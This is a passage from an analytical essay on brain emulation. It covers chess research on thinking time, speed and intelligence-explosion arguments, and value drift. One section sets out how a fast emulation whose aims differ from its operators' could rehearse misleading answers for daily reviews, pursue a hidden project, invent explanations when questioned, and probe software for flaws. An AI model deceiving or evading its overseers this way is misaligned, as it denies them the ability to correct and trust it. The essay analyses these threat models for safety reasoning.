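Chess should be one of the best cases for planning, because both players can see the whole position, tournaments fix the time allowed, and a computer can score each move.

*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) analysed three samples of blitz tournaments, in which each player had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5 percent of the usual time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81 percent of the variance in the players' ratings, and at least 64 percent according to *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026). Burns took this as evidence that differences in skill come largely from fast processes, such as recognising familiar patterns. But the same players can still win even if everyone plays much worse in blitz. The result is better evidence that thinking faster would change little about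 who wins if both sides did it.

Testing whether more time improves a chess player's moves requires comparing the same player at different speeds. Chabris and Hearst (2003) made this comparison for 23 grandmasters across hundreds of games. With about three minutes a move, they made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves, and with less than 30 seconds they made 6.85. A blunder here was generally a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the computer's choice.

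Chabris and Hearst called the difference substantial. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replied that it was small, since a sixfold cut in time had raised the number of blunders by only 36.5 percent. He argued that a player who relied mainly on search should have suffered more. But the formula above implies that a sixfold cut in time removes only 1.6 moves of foresight for a player who considers three options at each step, so even someone who relied on search alone might not get much worse. Gobet's better point is that a count of blunders misses the small errors that often add up to decide games between top players.

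Vidulich and Tsang counted errors of every size by 20 grandmasters in 104 pairs of games against the same opponents, played at an average of three minutes a move and at 7.5 seconds a move. At the faster speed, the average loss per move nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.38 pawns, and 18 of the 20 players did worse. The average change was 1.3 times the standard deviation of the changes from player to player ($d = 1.30$), a very large effect by the usual conventions.

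The two comparisons imply similar gains from extra time. Each doubling of thinking time cut blunders by about 11 percent in Chabris and Hearst's games, and the average loss per move by about 13 percent in Vidulich and Tsang's. If the same rate continued beyond three minutes a move, which neither study tested, thinking a hundred times as long would cut errors by 55 to 60 percent, so a grandmaster would play much better but still make mistakes.

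In an experiment by Moxley and colleagues (2012), as Vidulich and Tsang describe it, chess players thought aloud for up to five minutes about each position, and a computer scored both the first move they mentioned and the one they finally chose. Both the stronger players (average rating 2194) and the weaker ones (1836) ended with better moves than they had started with, especially in difficult positions, where only about a quarter of them stuck with their first idea. So even good players' first ideas are often wrong, and a few minutes' thought corrects some of them. Move quality explained rather little of the variation in players' skill, though. Chassy and colleagues point out that the quality of the first move accounted for 7.8 percent of the variance, and that of the final move for 15.2 percent.

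### Whether time can replace ability

In these studies both sides usually had the same amount of time, whereas a fast emulation would have more than its opponents. The closest comparison in chess is Garry Kasparov's matches against several masters or grandmasters at once. Against half a dozen opponents, he had perhaps a sixth as much time for each game as they did. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that Kasparov, then world champion, played only slightly below his usual level in these matches.

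According to Vidulich and Tsang, Kasparov's rating in these matches was 2646, down from his usual 2750, which critics said would have taken the best player in the world to about 60th place. Gobet includes four more matches and puts the median at 2682. Having six times as long to think was therefore worth about 70 to 100 rating points to Kasparov's opponents, though some of that may have come from his having to switch between games. A player with a 100-point lead should score about 64 percent of the points.

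Differences in ability can be much larger than this. In Chassy and colleagues' study, the weakest and strongest groups of experts were 585 points apart. If every sixfold increase in time were worth 70 to 100 points, a player in the weakest group would need tens of thousands to millions of times as long to play as well as the strongest. This is a crude extrapolation from one champion's results, and extra time would probably stop helping before that point. Similarly, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, whom Gobet quotes, observed that world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long.

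Time spent learning chess beforehand may be worth more than time spent choosing a move. Chassy and colleagues showed 63 chess players positions for five seconds each and asked who was winning and by how much. The players' chess ratings explained 44 percent of the variance in their errors, even though they had little time to search through possible moves. Players seem to build this quick understanding over years of practice. An emulation at $s = 1{,}000$ could fit ten years of practice against a chess program into less than four days. It might still not become a grandmaster, since some people improve much more than others from the same practice.

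### Where the returns fall off

Extra thought is worth little when the right move is obvious. Russek and colleagues compared shallow and deep computer searches of positions from more than 12 million online chess games. Players thought longer where the deeper search led to a better choice, and stronger players did so more consistently. Vidulich and Tsang's second study examined seven world champions in title matches. Moves played in under a minute usually contained fewer errors than slower ones, presumably because the champions saved their time for hard positions. The pattern reversed just before the deadline for move 40, when they had to play quickly regardless of the position. After the deadline they slowed down, and their errors fell sharply.

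Very hard problems can also take a lot of time without much result. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* reports an analysis in which the difficulty of the position predicted errors better than the player's skill did, and time pressure hardly mattered unless players had less than ten seconds for a move. Vidulich and Tsang found a large effect of time pressure, but their blitz games averaged 7.5 seconds a move, which is below that threshold. Together the results suggest that the first few seconds of thought are worth the most.

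Returns can stay high for longer in work that involves building and testing. In 2024 the evaluator METR compared AI agents with 61 human experts on RE-Bench, its set of seven AI research-engineering tasks. The experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts narrowly overtook them, and with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the agents. If the agents did no worse with more time, the experts' scores must have more than quadrupled between two hours and eight. By November 2026 METR was reporting that AI models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks, so the comparison with AI is out of date, but the experts' scores are still useful evidence about people.

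Those returns don't apply directly to an emulation. The experts spent some of the first two hours reading the instructions and getting anything to work at all. They also used the time to run programs and look at the results, and a faster mind would have to wait for those programs unless they ran faster too. The 32-hour figure comes from taking the best of several shorter attempts, so it measures the value of trying again.

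### Problems that thinking can't solve

Some problems lack the information needed to solve them. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a seller's lowest price is 8 million dollars (hypothesis $A$) or 9 million (hypothesis $B$). By Bayes' rule, the evidence $E$ changes the odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If the seller would have sent the same emails in either case, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. The buyer won't learn which case is true by rereading the emails, no matter how long they spend, but a five-minute phone call to one of the seller's former customers might settle the matter.

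Thinking does help when people have overlooked something in the evidence they already have. The seller's published accounts might show a large debt due in March, which makes a low price more likely. Yudkowsky's story relies on the idea that people usually learn far less from their data than they could. That is plausible, but the amount left to find is limited, and nobody can know it in advance. Chess players can see the whole position, so studies of chess probably overstate how much thinking helps with most other problems.

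### A hundred days between meetings

Suppose an emulation runs at $s = 100$, well above the few times human speed that seems attainable for an early one. Its operators want to buy a large number of computer chips, and negotiations with the seller begin tomorrow. They give the emulation the task of preparing and will meet it again in 24 hours, after 100 subjective days. If it works eight hours a day, it has 800 working hours, which it might divide like this:

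| Preparation | Subjective hours |
|---|---|
| Reading 6 million words (about 60 books) of contracts, accounts and trade news | 400 |
| Holding 50 mock negotiations of two hours each, with a copy of itself as the seller | 100 |
| Planning for 5 opening offers, 4 responses to each and 4 more to each of those: 80 sequences at 3 hours each | 240 |
| Leaving the plan for two weeks, then rereading it for mistakes | 60 |

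A human negotiator with three months' notice could do the same, except for rehearsing with a copy. The emulation's operators get the benefit of those three months overnight. The emulation spends most of the time learning. It searches only three rounds of offers because a fourth, with four more responses to each sequence, would take 960 hours, which is more than the total time available.

The emulation can't use the hundred days to work out the seller's lowest price unless the evidence for it is already in the files. If it emails a question to a supplier who answers in an hour, it waits four subjective days for the reply. It also won't know how the real seller reacts to an offer. The mock negotiations against a copy of itself may even mislead it, because the copy shares its assumptions and is likely to be surprised by the same things.

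Speed also helps during the talks. If the emulation is advising the operators, a ten-second pause gives it 17 minutes to consider what the seller has just said. That is a bigger increase than going from blitz to standard chess, where having 24 times as long per move roughly halved the grandmasters' losses. The extra time could matter a great deal when the seller proposes an unfamiliar clause and wants an answer, but it won't help much with an offer that everyone expected.

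### When the emulation's aims differ from the operators'

Speed doesn't change an emulation's aims, but if it already wants something its operators would refuse, it can prepare for the daily meeting as it prepared for the seller. It can predict their questions, draft answers, and check those answers against everything it has told them. If each day's assigned work takes 70 of its 100 subjective days, it has 30 left for a project of its own, and after a week it has spent seven subjective months on that project. The operators have only an hour a day for review, so they hear a short summary of the assigned work.

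An emulation working against its operators can use the extra time to study their procedures more thoroughly than they have, plan several steps past their likely responses, and find the flaws in its plan before they do. If an operator notices something odd and takes ten minutes to fetch a colleague, an emulation running 100 times faster than a person has about 17 subjective hours to think of an explanation or do something else.

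Missing information also limits harmful plans. The emulation can't find out whether the operators will believe a particular lie without telling it to them, and it sees their reaction only once a day. If an attempt fails, it might not get another. Plans that involve software are more worrying, because an emulation with a copy of the relevant program could look for a flaw and test it thousands of times without contacting anyone. It would need only one flaw, and it could wait for a convenient day to use it.

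### Objections to the value of planning time

Surprises can ruin a long plan however much time went into it. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of going as expected, the whole plan has only a 35 percent chance. A fast planner can improve those odds by making a new plan when something goes wrong. If it could repair half of the failures in time, each step would have a 95 percent chance of success and the whole plan 60 percent. Replanning works well in a negotiation, where a setback usually means making another offer, but it works for a secret plan only if the operators don't notice what went wrong.

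Another objection is that a fast mind still has to wait for experiments. The usual reply is that a fast thinker can choose better experiments. Say there are sixteen possible designs for a part, only one of them works, and each test takes a day. Testing them one by one may take fifteen days, but tests that each rule out half of the remaining designs would take four. Careful thought makes the work almost four times faster in this example, but even an emulation at $s = 100$ would need those four days. The objection therefore holds for most of biology and engineering.

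The operators would probably also have fast help of their own, since capable AI will very likely exist by then. If both sides can think a hundred times faster, neither has a time advantage, and Burns's results suggest that ability would largely decide the outcome, as it does when two chess players both have to move quickly.

Fast assistants don't make the operators faster, though. If a person has to approve each response, the emulation can think for hours in the meantime. Letting the assistants act without approval removes this delay, but the operators then have to trust another mind that works too quickly for them to follow. The assistants also need the right information. If they see only the emulation's daily report, more thinking may help them no more than it helped the buyer who kept rereading the seller's emails.

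## Whether improvements would feed on one another

An emulation with time to spare could work on whatever limits it, such as the speed of its chips or the quality of its own thinking. If each improvement made the next one easier or faster, the result could be an intelligence explosion, a run of improvements that ends far above human ability. The two main arguments for expecting one are based on speed and on intelligence. Nobody can test either on an emulation yet, but simple calculations show how much their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

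### Faster minds designing faster chips

The shortest version of the speed argument is a mailing-list message by Yudkowsky (1996). Chalmers calls the predicted result a "speed explosion" and sets out the idea alongside the intelligence explosion. It has three premises:

1. Engineers working at human speed take two years to double the speed of computers.
2. Engineers who think $s$ times as fast do the same work in $1/s$ of the time.
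3. An emulation runs twice as fast on a computer that is twice as fast.

Suppose a team of emulated engineers starts at human speed. Their first design takes two years. They move to the new chips, think twice as fast, and finish the next design in one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

After four years of wall-clock time, they would have completed infinitely many designs and would be thinking infinitely fast. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, but argues that speed might still approach the physical limits, which are probably far above the speed of a brain.

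The series leaves out the factory. Sotala names the time it takes to build the computers as one thing that could stop a speed explosion. If each generation also needs six months of manufacturing, which faster thinking doesn't shorten, the time to complete $n$ generations is

$$T_n = 4\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^n}\right) + \frac{n}{2} \text{ years}$$

| Generations | Speed-up factor | Years, design only | Years, with manufacturing |
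|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 20 | about 1,000,000 | 4.0 | 14 |

The four-year limit disappears because each generation adds manufacturing time. Speed still doubles about twice a year, since later generations take barely more than six months each. But if manufacturing took two years per generation, speed would never double faster than every two years, the rate the human engineers achieved at the start.

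The third premise is doubtful for emulations. Their speed depends heavily on how quickly chips exchange messages, and links between chips have improved by a factor of only about 1.4 every two years. If each generation made emulations 1.4 times as fast, the limit, ignoring manufacturing time, would be seven years instead of four. With six months of manufacturing per generation, a thousandfold speed-up would take about 17 years.

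Hanson (1996) objected to the second premise the next day, saying that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computing power would double every two *subjective* years. One reason for doubt is that engineers use computers to design chips. Human engineers have had faster computers for each new generation of chips, but have not become faster themselves. Emulations would speed up along with their computers, as Salamon points out, so their design software would never seem to get faster. Each generation might then take them more than two subjective years.

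Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had made a related argument that depends on the number of researchers rather than their speed. Let $c$ be the number of computer scientists, human and artificial, as a multiple of the starting number. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, and $R$ the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R\,x \qquad\qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = A\,c$$

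In Solomonoff's model, money buys artificial researchers, and the larger research community makes computing cheaper, so the same money buys more researchers the next year. The model assumes that the original community would halve the price of computing every four years. If spending is enough, at the starting price, to add a tenth of the original community each year, the community becomes infinitely large after about 11 years. Cutting spending to a tenth of that only delays this to about 21 years. Solomonoff warned that an infinity like this usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and predicted a more modest hundredfold growth over the 11 years at the higher spending.

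Solomonoff's version fits early emulations better than Yudkowsky's, because extra copies are much easier to get than extra speed. But Solomonoff's version assumes that twice as many researchers would make computing cheaper twice as fast. Some of their work has to be done in sequence, so the gain would be smaller.

### Better minds designing better minds

Chalmers's argument about intelligence uses three levels. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

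1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Soon after" means within decades. Each premise applies only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to create others. A disaster or a ban could stop them, or they might not want to do it.

A working emulation of an average person would count as AI by definition, so the doubts begin with the step from AI to AI+. Chalmers argues for that step on the grounds that people will build AI by an "extendible" method, one that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary programming is extendible because almost every program can be improved, but human reproduction isn't, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children.

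Chalmers describes brain emulation, like reproduction, as a method that is "not obviously extendible". Beyond a certain point, improving the method only makes the copy more accurate, and a perfect copy would be exactly as intelligent as the original. Emulation might still speed up progress toward AI+, because emulated researchers could work faster or in large groups, people could modify the emulations, or experiments on them could reveal how thinking works. But Chalmers concludes that the increase in intelligence would have to come from some other method.

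Yudkowsky took a similar view in comments on Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), describing emulations as modified humans that would be very hard to improve without superhuman intelligence. Hanson had predicted that developers would soon make emulations several orders of magnitude cheaper by cutting corners and checking that the emulations stayed sane. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it mad would also know enough to make it smarter. That seems right for savings that come from understanding what a circuit does, but it's less convincing for savings from storing numbers less precisely or skipping inactive synapses, since developers would learn little about intelligence from those changes.

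Even if someone finds a way to improve an emulation, the improvements have to keep coming. Chalmers calls the key assumption the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, a 10 percent gain might lead to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If the first gain is 10 percent and each later one is $r$ times as large as the one before, ability after $N$ improvements is

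$$(1 + 0.1)(1 + 0.1\,r)(1 + 0.1\,r^2)\cdots(1 + 0.1\,r^{N-1})$$

times the starting level.

| Each gain compared with the previous one | After 10 improvements | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| half as large ($r = 0.5$) | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 10% smaller ($r = 0.9$) | 1.9 times | 2.7 times |
| 1% smaller ($r = 0.99$) | 2.5 times | about 17,000 times |
| the same ($r = 1$) | 2.6 times | no limit |

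The long-run result is extremely sensitive to $r$, which nobody knows. Even after the first ten improvements, an observer would struggle to tell whether the process had a limit.

For an emulation that edits its own brain, $r$ may be fairly low, because it would probably make the easiest changes first, and each change would take its brain further from the ones neuroscientists had studied, so old findings might no longer apply. But the emulation would also learn more about brains from every experiment, and a discovery about how one circuit works could make many later edits easier. Chalmers thinks that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design, and gives the example of Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer when an average person would have invented nothing important. But Turing also had good training and able colleagues, so his example is weak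 evidence about the effect of intelligence alone.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied the argument for an intelligence explosion, as Chalmers recounts in his reply to critics. Suppose we train a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". This hasn't happened, perhaps because pupils' brains limit how much even the best teacher can achieve. An emulation that only learns has the same limits, but one that can enlarge or redesign its brain might escape them. The parody is therefore a stronger objection to an explosion driven by learning than to one driven by self-modification.

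Computer chess shows falling returns, though partly because of the scale used to measure progress. Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, plots the ratings of chess programs since the 1980s and finds a nearly straight line, although computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. Every extra 100 rating points multiplies a player's odds by about 1.8, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Chalmers notes more generally that his argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. Chess programs also don't design their successors, so their history is little evidence of whether gains would feed back.

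Returns might also fall because each improvement takes longer, even if the gains stay the same size. In the 1996 exchange, Hanson suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky answered that computers would speed up enough to make up for any such difficulty. That would be true if speed became infinite after four years. But if each generation of computers takes six months to manufacture, speed eventually doubles only twice a year. If each step in intelligence then needed ten times as much thinking as the last, progress would be remarkably fast but steady, at about one step every 20 months.

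Chalmers suggests that even if intelligence stops rising, speed and numbers alone might produce something close to superintelligence, such as a being that could do in one second what the hundreds of scientists of the Manhattan Project did in five years. That being would have to run about 158 million times faster than a person. Even Hanson's speculative fast emulations reach only about a million times human speed, and the best estimate for a first emulation is about five times.

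### Why emulations might soon give way to other AI

An emulation could set off an intelligence explosion without improving its own brain, by writing a successor that is easier to improve. Emulated researchers could do this faster than people, so Salamon says emulation is "not a stable state". A world with emulations would end up with other AI unless something stopped the research altogether.

Shulman made the same point to Hanson in 2008. Suppose an emulation could study a century of relevant work in eight hours, then split into a million copies running at 1,000 times human speed. Shulman asked whether Hanson really believed that these copies would fail to write a superhuman AI within a month. Studying a century of work in eight hours requires running about 110,000 times faster than a person, so the example doesn't describe early emulations. Slower emulations could still study, copy themselves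 and work on AI in the same way, and the argument holds as long as they design AI faster than people would have.

Bostrom therefore treats emulation as the first of two transitions, the second being to synthetic AI (AI that doesn't copy a brain). According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online summary of part of his book, he thinks that starting with emulation probably makes the first transition safer, but that the total risk of both is unclear. Suppose, using invented numbers, that going straight to synthetic AI carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and the transition to emulations carries 5 percent. Emulation first is then safer only if it cuts the risk of the later transition below about 16 percent, since $0.95 \times 0.84 \approx 0.80$. In this example, emulations would have to help substantially with AI safety to justify their own risk.

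Bostrom is more in favour of promoting emulation if people seem unlikely to solve the problem of controlling AI by themselves, and less in favour if emulation research is likely to produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows methods from the brain without copying a particular person's. Salamon has the same worry about neuromorphic AI, because better hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience all help with building it too.

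The argument assumes that emulations come first. Highly capable AI is now very likely to arrive before them, so the AI transition, which Bostrom expected to come second, will probably be over or well under way by the time anyone runs a human emulation.

### What a four-year lead would buy

The best argument that emulations would make AI safer is that they would allow more subjective time for safety work. Salamon uses the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. If the leading project in an AI race had a similar lead and got emulations first, emulations running at $s = 1{,}000$ would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures.

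Fast researchers would also have more time to watch an experimental AI train and decide whether to stop it. At $s = 1{,}000$, an hour of training would feel like about six weeks to an emulated researcher. Salamon also suggests that people could prepare safety measures before the first emulation exists, because emulations would be much like humans and so more predictable than an unfamiliar AI.

But the 4,000 years depend on a speed that early emulations almost certainly won't reach. At $s = 5$, a four-year lead gives 20 subjective years. That would still be valuable, and many copies could share the work, but they couldn't fit 4,000 years of successive discoveries into 20. Each subjective year at $s = 5$ would also cost about $70 million, by the estimate given earlier. Even if a subjective year cost no more on faster hardware, 4,000 years of one researcher's time would cost $280 billion.

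The lead may be much shorter than four years. Hanson expects a successful emulation to attract enormous investment at once, and doubts that the first project could be much more than a year ahead. At $s = 5$, one year gives only five subjective years. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that Bostrom thinks the order in which the technologies mature affects how much warning people get, so the lead might depend on which matures last. If everyone is waiting for sufficiently fast chips, several projects may succeed almost together. A surprise in neuroscience could put one project further ahead, provided it can keep the secret. Shulman notes that the Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism.

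Rivals could also end the lead without emulations, by building a dangerous AI directly. The leader would have to finish its safety research by then, however many subjective years of work remained.

The leader may not want to use its lead for safety work, either. Hanson thinks the revenue from selling emulated labour would be almost irresistible. Shulman expects a government to take over any such project before it could sell much, but a government would have its own uses for the emulations, including military ones. Speed also helps a project design a more powerful AI just as much as it helps make one safe. The project gets extra years of safety work only if it holds off building the AI for all that time, even though its researchers may believe they already know how.

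### Hanson's alternative: a faster economy

Hanson accepts that emulations would improve chips and the software that runs emulations, which would speed up further progress. But he doubts that the gains would go to a single mind or project. In the 2008 scenario, dozens of groups try to build an emulation once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. The winner looks for ways to make its emulation cheaper, finds large savings at first, then must rely on thousands of small ones. It starts to sell emulated labour, but gaining regulators' approval and customers' trust takes months or years. Meanwhile, its methods leak. Its owners become immensely rich, and its country might become as dominant as Britain was after the Industrial Revolution, but neither takes over the world.

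The whole economy then grows faster. Bostrom reports Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years in the hunter-gatherer era, every 909 years in the farming era, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. In a later talk Hanson suggested a month, and the Foresight Institute (2023) summarises his view that the transition to an emulation economy could take less than a decade. The two-week estimate extrapolates from only two earlier changes, so it is little more than a guess.

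Growth this fast is a problem for Hanson's own argument. If a project's wealth doubled every month, a rival that started a year later would be 12 doublings behind, with about 1/4,000 of the leader's wealth. A one-year lead is small only if others share in the growth from the start, by trading with the leader or copying its methods.

Shulman thinks the leader would keep the gains by employing its own emulations as researchers. Let $K$ be the researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, $h$ the amount of hardware, and $e(K)$ the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

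$$\frac{dK}{dt} = h \times e(K)$$

More research makes emulations more efficient, so the same hardware runs more researchers. Shulman argues that a large enough increase in hardware would turn slow progress into an explosion. But in this equation, ten times the hardware only makes progress ten times as fast. If the gains in efficiency run out, the number of researchers levels off. With more hardware this happens sooner, but at the same level of efficiency. The extra speed could still matter in a race, because the leader might make ten years' progress in the year before its rivals catch up.

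Hanson replied that the leader has no special advantage in research, because of opportunity cost. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and could earn $100 an hour working for someone else. A leader that uses the engineer for research gives up that $100, which is also what a rival would pay to hire one. This argument holds for the first few copies, but renting out millions would drive down the price, so the last copies would add hardly more to the leader's income than the $10 an hour they cost to run. The leader could then use further copies for research at close to $10 an hour, while rivals still paid the market price. Renting copies out might also reveal how they work. On a large scale, therefore, Shulman seems to have the better argument.

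The first emulation would be nowhere near that scale. It would cost an estimated $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, hundreds of times as much as a good human engineer. The feedback that Shulman describes can't begin until emulated research becomes cheaper than human research. Emulated research would also have to be worth buying when other AI could do the same work. Before emulations could contribute much, people and existing AI, working in many competing projects, would have to produce most of the efficiency gains that Hanson expects.

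Thousands of copies would amount to a single runaway project only if they kept working together. Shulman argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Hanson doubts that the copies would stay that united, and points out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. As a remedy, Shulman proposes regularly returning copies to a saved state and testing how learning and editing have affected their values. Doing this every week would keep a project's researchers loyal, but they would forget whatever they had learned that week and not written down.

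## Whether the emulation would keep its values

Returning copies to a saved state keeps them loyal only if the mind in that state was loyal. Brain emulation is appealing partly because it seems to guarantee a good starting point, since the program starts as a human being and so should have human values. Eth (2017) gives a full version of this argument in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. Programmers who build an AI from nothing have to learn how to give it any chosen values at all, and then specify things like fairness and happiness in a form it can use. People who copy a brain can skip both jobs, because the copy already has the original person's compassion.

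Eth expects safety to follow a J-shaped curve as AI becomes more brain-like. Safety would fall at first, because brain-like systems are messy and hard to direct, and rise steeply only once the AI copies a human brain closely enough to keep human values.

The contrast between emulations and other AI has weakened since 2017 because, as djbinder points out, language models trained on human writing already contain a rich model of human values and moral reasoning. But a language model that can describe fairness does not necessarily care about it, whereas an emulation of a fair-minded person presumably would.

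The reassuring argument needs three premises:

1. The emulation is a faithful copy of a particular person.
2. That person would be trustworthy in the emulation's position.
3. The copy's values last under its new conditions.

Nobody can test these on a human emulation yet, so what follows is argument, with some calculations from invented numbers.

### How faithful the copy would have to be

Eth argues that builders could tolerate small mistakes because brains cope well with small disturbances, and that psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in a human mind. But an error in the learning rules could change an emulation's personality gradually, as long-term drug use would, so a psychiatrist who examined it in the first week might find nothing wrong. According to an article from MIT's McGovern Institute, scientists also have no consensus on what "good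 enough" means for an emulation.

Machine learning could make such errors harder to see. Suppose modellers know the rule $f$ that governs a brain's moment-to-moment activity, but have too few measurements to work out the rule $h$ by which it learns. They could train an artificial neural network to stand in for $h$ until the emulation does well on tests. The tests would probably measure usefulness, such as how fast the emulation learns a new job, because usefulness is easier to score than likeness to a particular person. The emulation might then do well on the tests while learning differently from a human.

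*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay posted on LessWrong in 2026, warns that a system with gaps filled in this way could pass for human over thirty seconds but become steadily more alien as it learned. For example, if the substitute rule made unpleasant memories fade slightly too fast, the copy would seem like itself for weeks, but after some years it might remember hardly any of its failures and take risks the original person never would have.

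The essay describes a true human emulation as "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most things a human mind can). It considers the risk of having one probably worth taking, given the danger from other AI. But it objects to the research leading up to one, because partial emulations would come first, and AI companies could take whatever made them capable without waiting for the parts that make people humane. It therefore argues that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the problem would do harm.

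One commenter replied that such leaks would hardly matter, because AI companies already have no trouble improving their systems. That seems right as long as AI research continues at its present pace. The essay's defence is that leaks would matter during a pause in AI research, because emulation projects would keep producing the kind of knowledge the pause was meant to hold back. djbinder thinks emulations could do much for safety only during a long pause, so the leaks would matter in the same situation where emulations would be most useful.

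### Who would volunteer

Eth expects the first people emulated to be more ethical than average. Few people would want to upload someone much less ethical than themselves, and there will probably be a public debate about whom to choose while the technology is new.

However, the volunteers also choose themselves. Present scanning methods would kill them, and early attempts might well fail, so any healthy person who agreed would be unusually tolerant of risk. That trait might later make the emulation careless about editing itself. Self-improvement by trial and error would add a second kind of selection, because an emulation would have to make large numbers of damaged copies of itself, and the emulations most troubled by that would refuse.

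Scanning the preserved brains of people who have died would reduce this bias, since agreeing to a scan after death doesn't require much willingness to take risks. But people who arrange to have their brains preserved are not typical either. If Schons is right that the first emulations will combine data from many brains, there will be no original person whose character anyone could check.

djbinder also doubts the assumption that a human is the safer choice. Developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have put much more effort into designing and testing it. An emulation would be just as open to inspection as a language model, but nobody would have designed it, and a good record as a human employee says little about how someone would behave as software.

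Choosing a person to copy is a far more serious decision than ordinary hiring. Suppose 1 percent of the applicants who pass the screening would abuse the job. An organisation that hires 1,000 different people will have about ten bad employees, and 990 others who might notice them. If it instead makes 1,000 copies of one applicant, it will probably have no bad employees, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 will be bad.

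### Power and distance from other people

People behave well partly because of what they want and partly because of what others would do if they behaved badly. An emulation far more capable than the people around it would have much less to fear from them. Another commenter on the 2026 essay points out that humans are not perfectly aligned with one another, and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well. We can't tell from history how much of this comes from power changing people, because many rulers were people who had sought power. The answer matters little to the operators, because an emulation could keep exactly the values of the original person and still behave worse if fear of other people had been holding that person back.

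The essay mentions that an emulation could be both very powerful and disconnected from humanity. High speed would make the disconnection worse. At $s = 1{,}000$, a two-second smile would seem to last 33 minutes, and no one responds emotionally to a smile that slow. An emulation could keep its full capacity for compassion but rarely encounter anything that aroused it. It would probably talk mostly to copies of itself, which would share its opinions and seldom correct them.

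### Four ways for values to change

Value drift is a change in what a mind wants that the mind, or those who trusted it, would not have approved beforehand. It could happen in four ways, which need different precautions.

| Cause | What happens | Does anyone intend to change values? |
|---|---|---|
| Long experience | the learning rule $h$ changes the connections $W$ as usual | no |
| Edits for ability | someone changes $W$ or the global settings $\theta$ to improve memory, reasoning and so on | no |
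| Edits to motives | someone changes what the emulation wants or feels | yes |
| Selection among copies | operators keep some copies and delete others | usually not |

**Long experience** could change an emulation's values even if it had no access to its code. Over forty years, people often lose or find religious faith, or change their politics. An emulation at $s = 1{,}000$ would live through forty years in about 15 days, so operators who were away for two weeks would return to someone decades older than the person they had trusted. At $s = 5$, those forty years would take eight years.

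The LessWrong writer TsviBT argues that a highly capable mind can't avoid changing in this way, because it needs a source of new knowledge, and that source involves changing ideas the mind had treated as fundamental. For example, an emulation that wants to protect people might become convinced that its own short-lived copies are people. It would still want to protect people, but it would now object to its own daily use of those copies. Preventing this kind of change would require stopping the emulation from thinking about what a person is.

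**Edits for ability** could change values by accident. If minor changes in brain chemistry noticeably alter personality, as djbinder argues, then making someone much more intelligent is a far larger intervention, with effects that nobody could easily interpret. Small risks also add up. In the earlier example, doubling an emulation's ability took about 70 edits. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of changing its values in some way that the tests missed, the chance of at least one such change would be

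$$1 - 0.99^{70} \approx 51\%$$

To keep the total below 5 percent, each edit would need a risk of less than about 1 in 1,400.

Eth acknowledges that every modification risks value drift, but expects emulations to avoid changes that would turn them into someone they didn't want to be. They would surely try, but trying only protects them from edits whose effects they can predict, and a trial-and-error search mostly uses edits that nobody understands.

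Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and the brain, gives a reason for more optimism in a comment on the 2026 essay. He thinks that innate human drives come from a "Steering Subsystem", separate from the cortex, which does most of the learning. If so, engineers who edited only the cortex might leave the drives unchanged. But the drives depend on information from the rest of the brain. A drive to comfort someone in pain does nothing if an edited cortex no longer recognises pain. Engineers also couldn't yet check that the drives were intact. Byrnes describes the system as a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and researchers carefully characterise only about ten a year, so characterising them all at that rate would take centuries.

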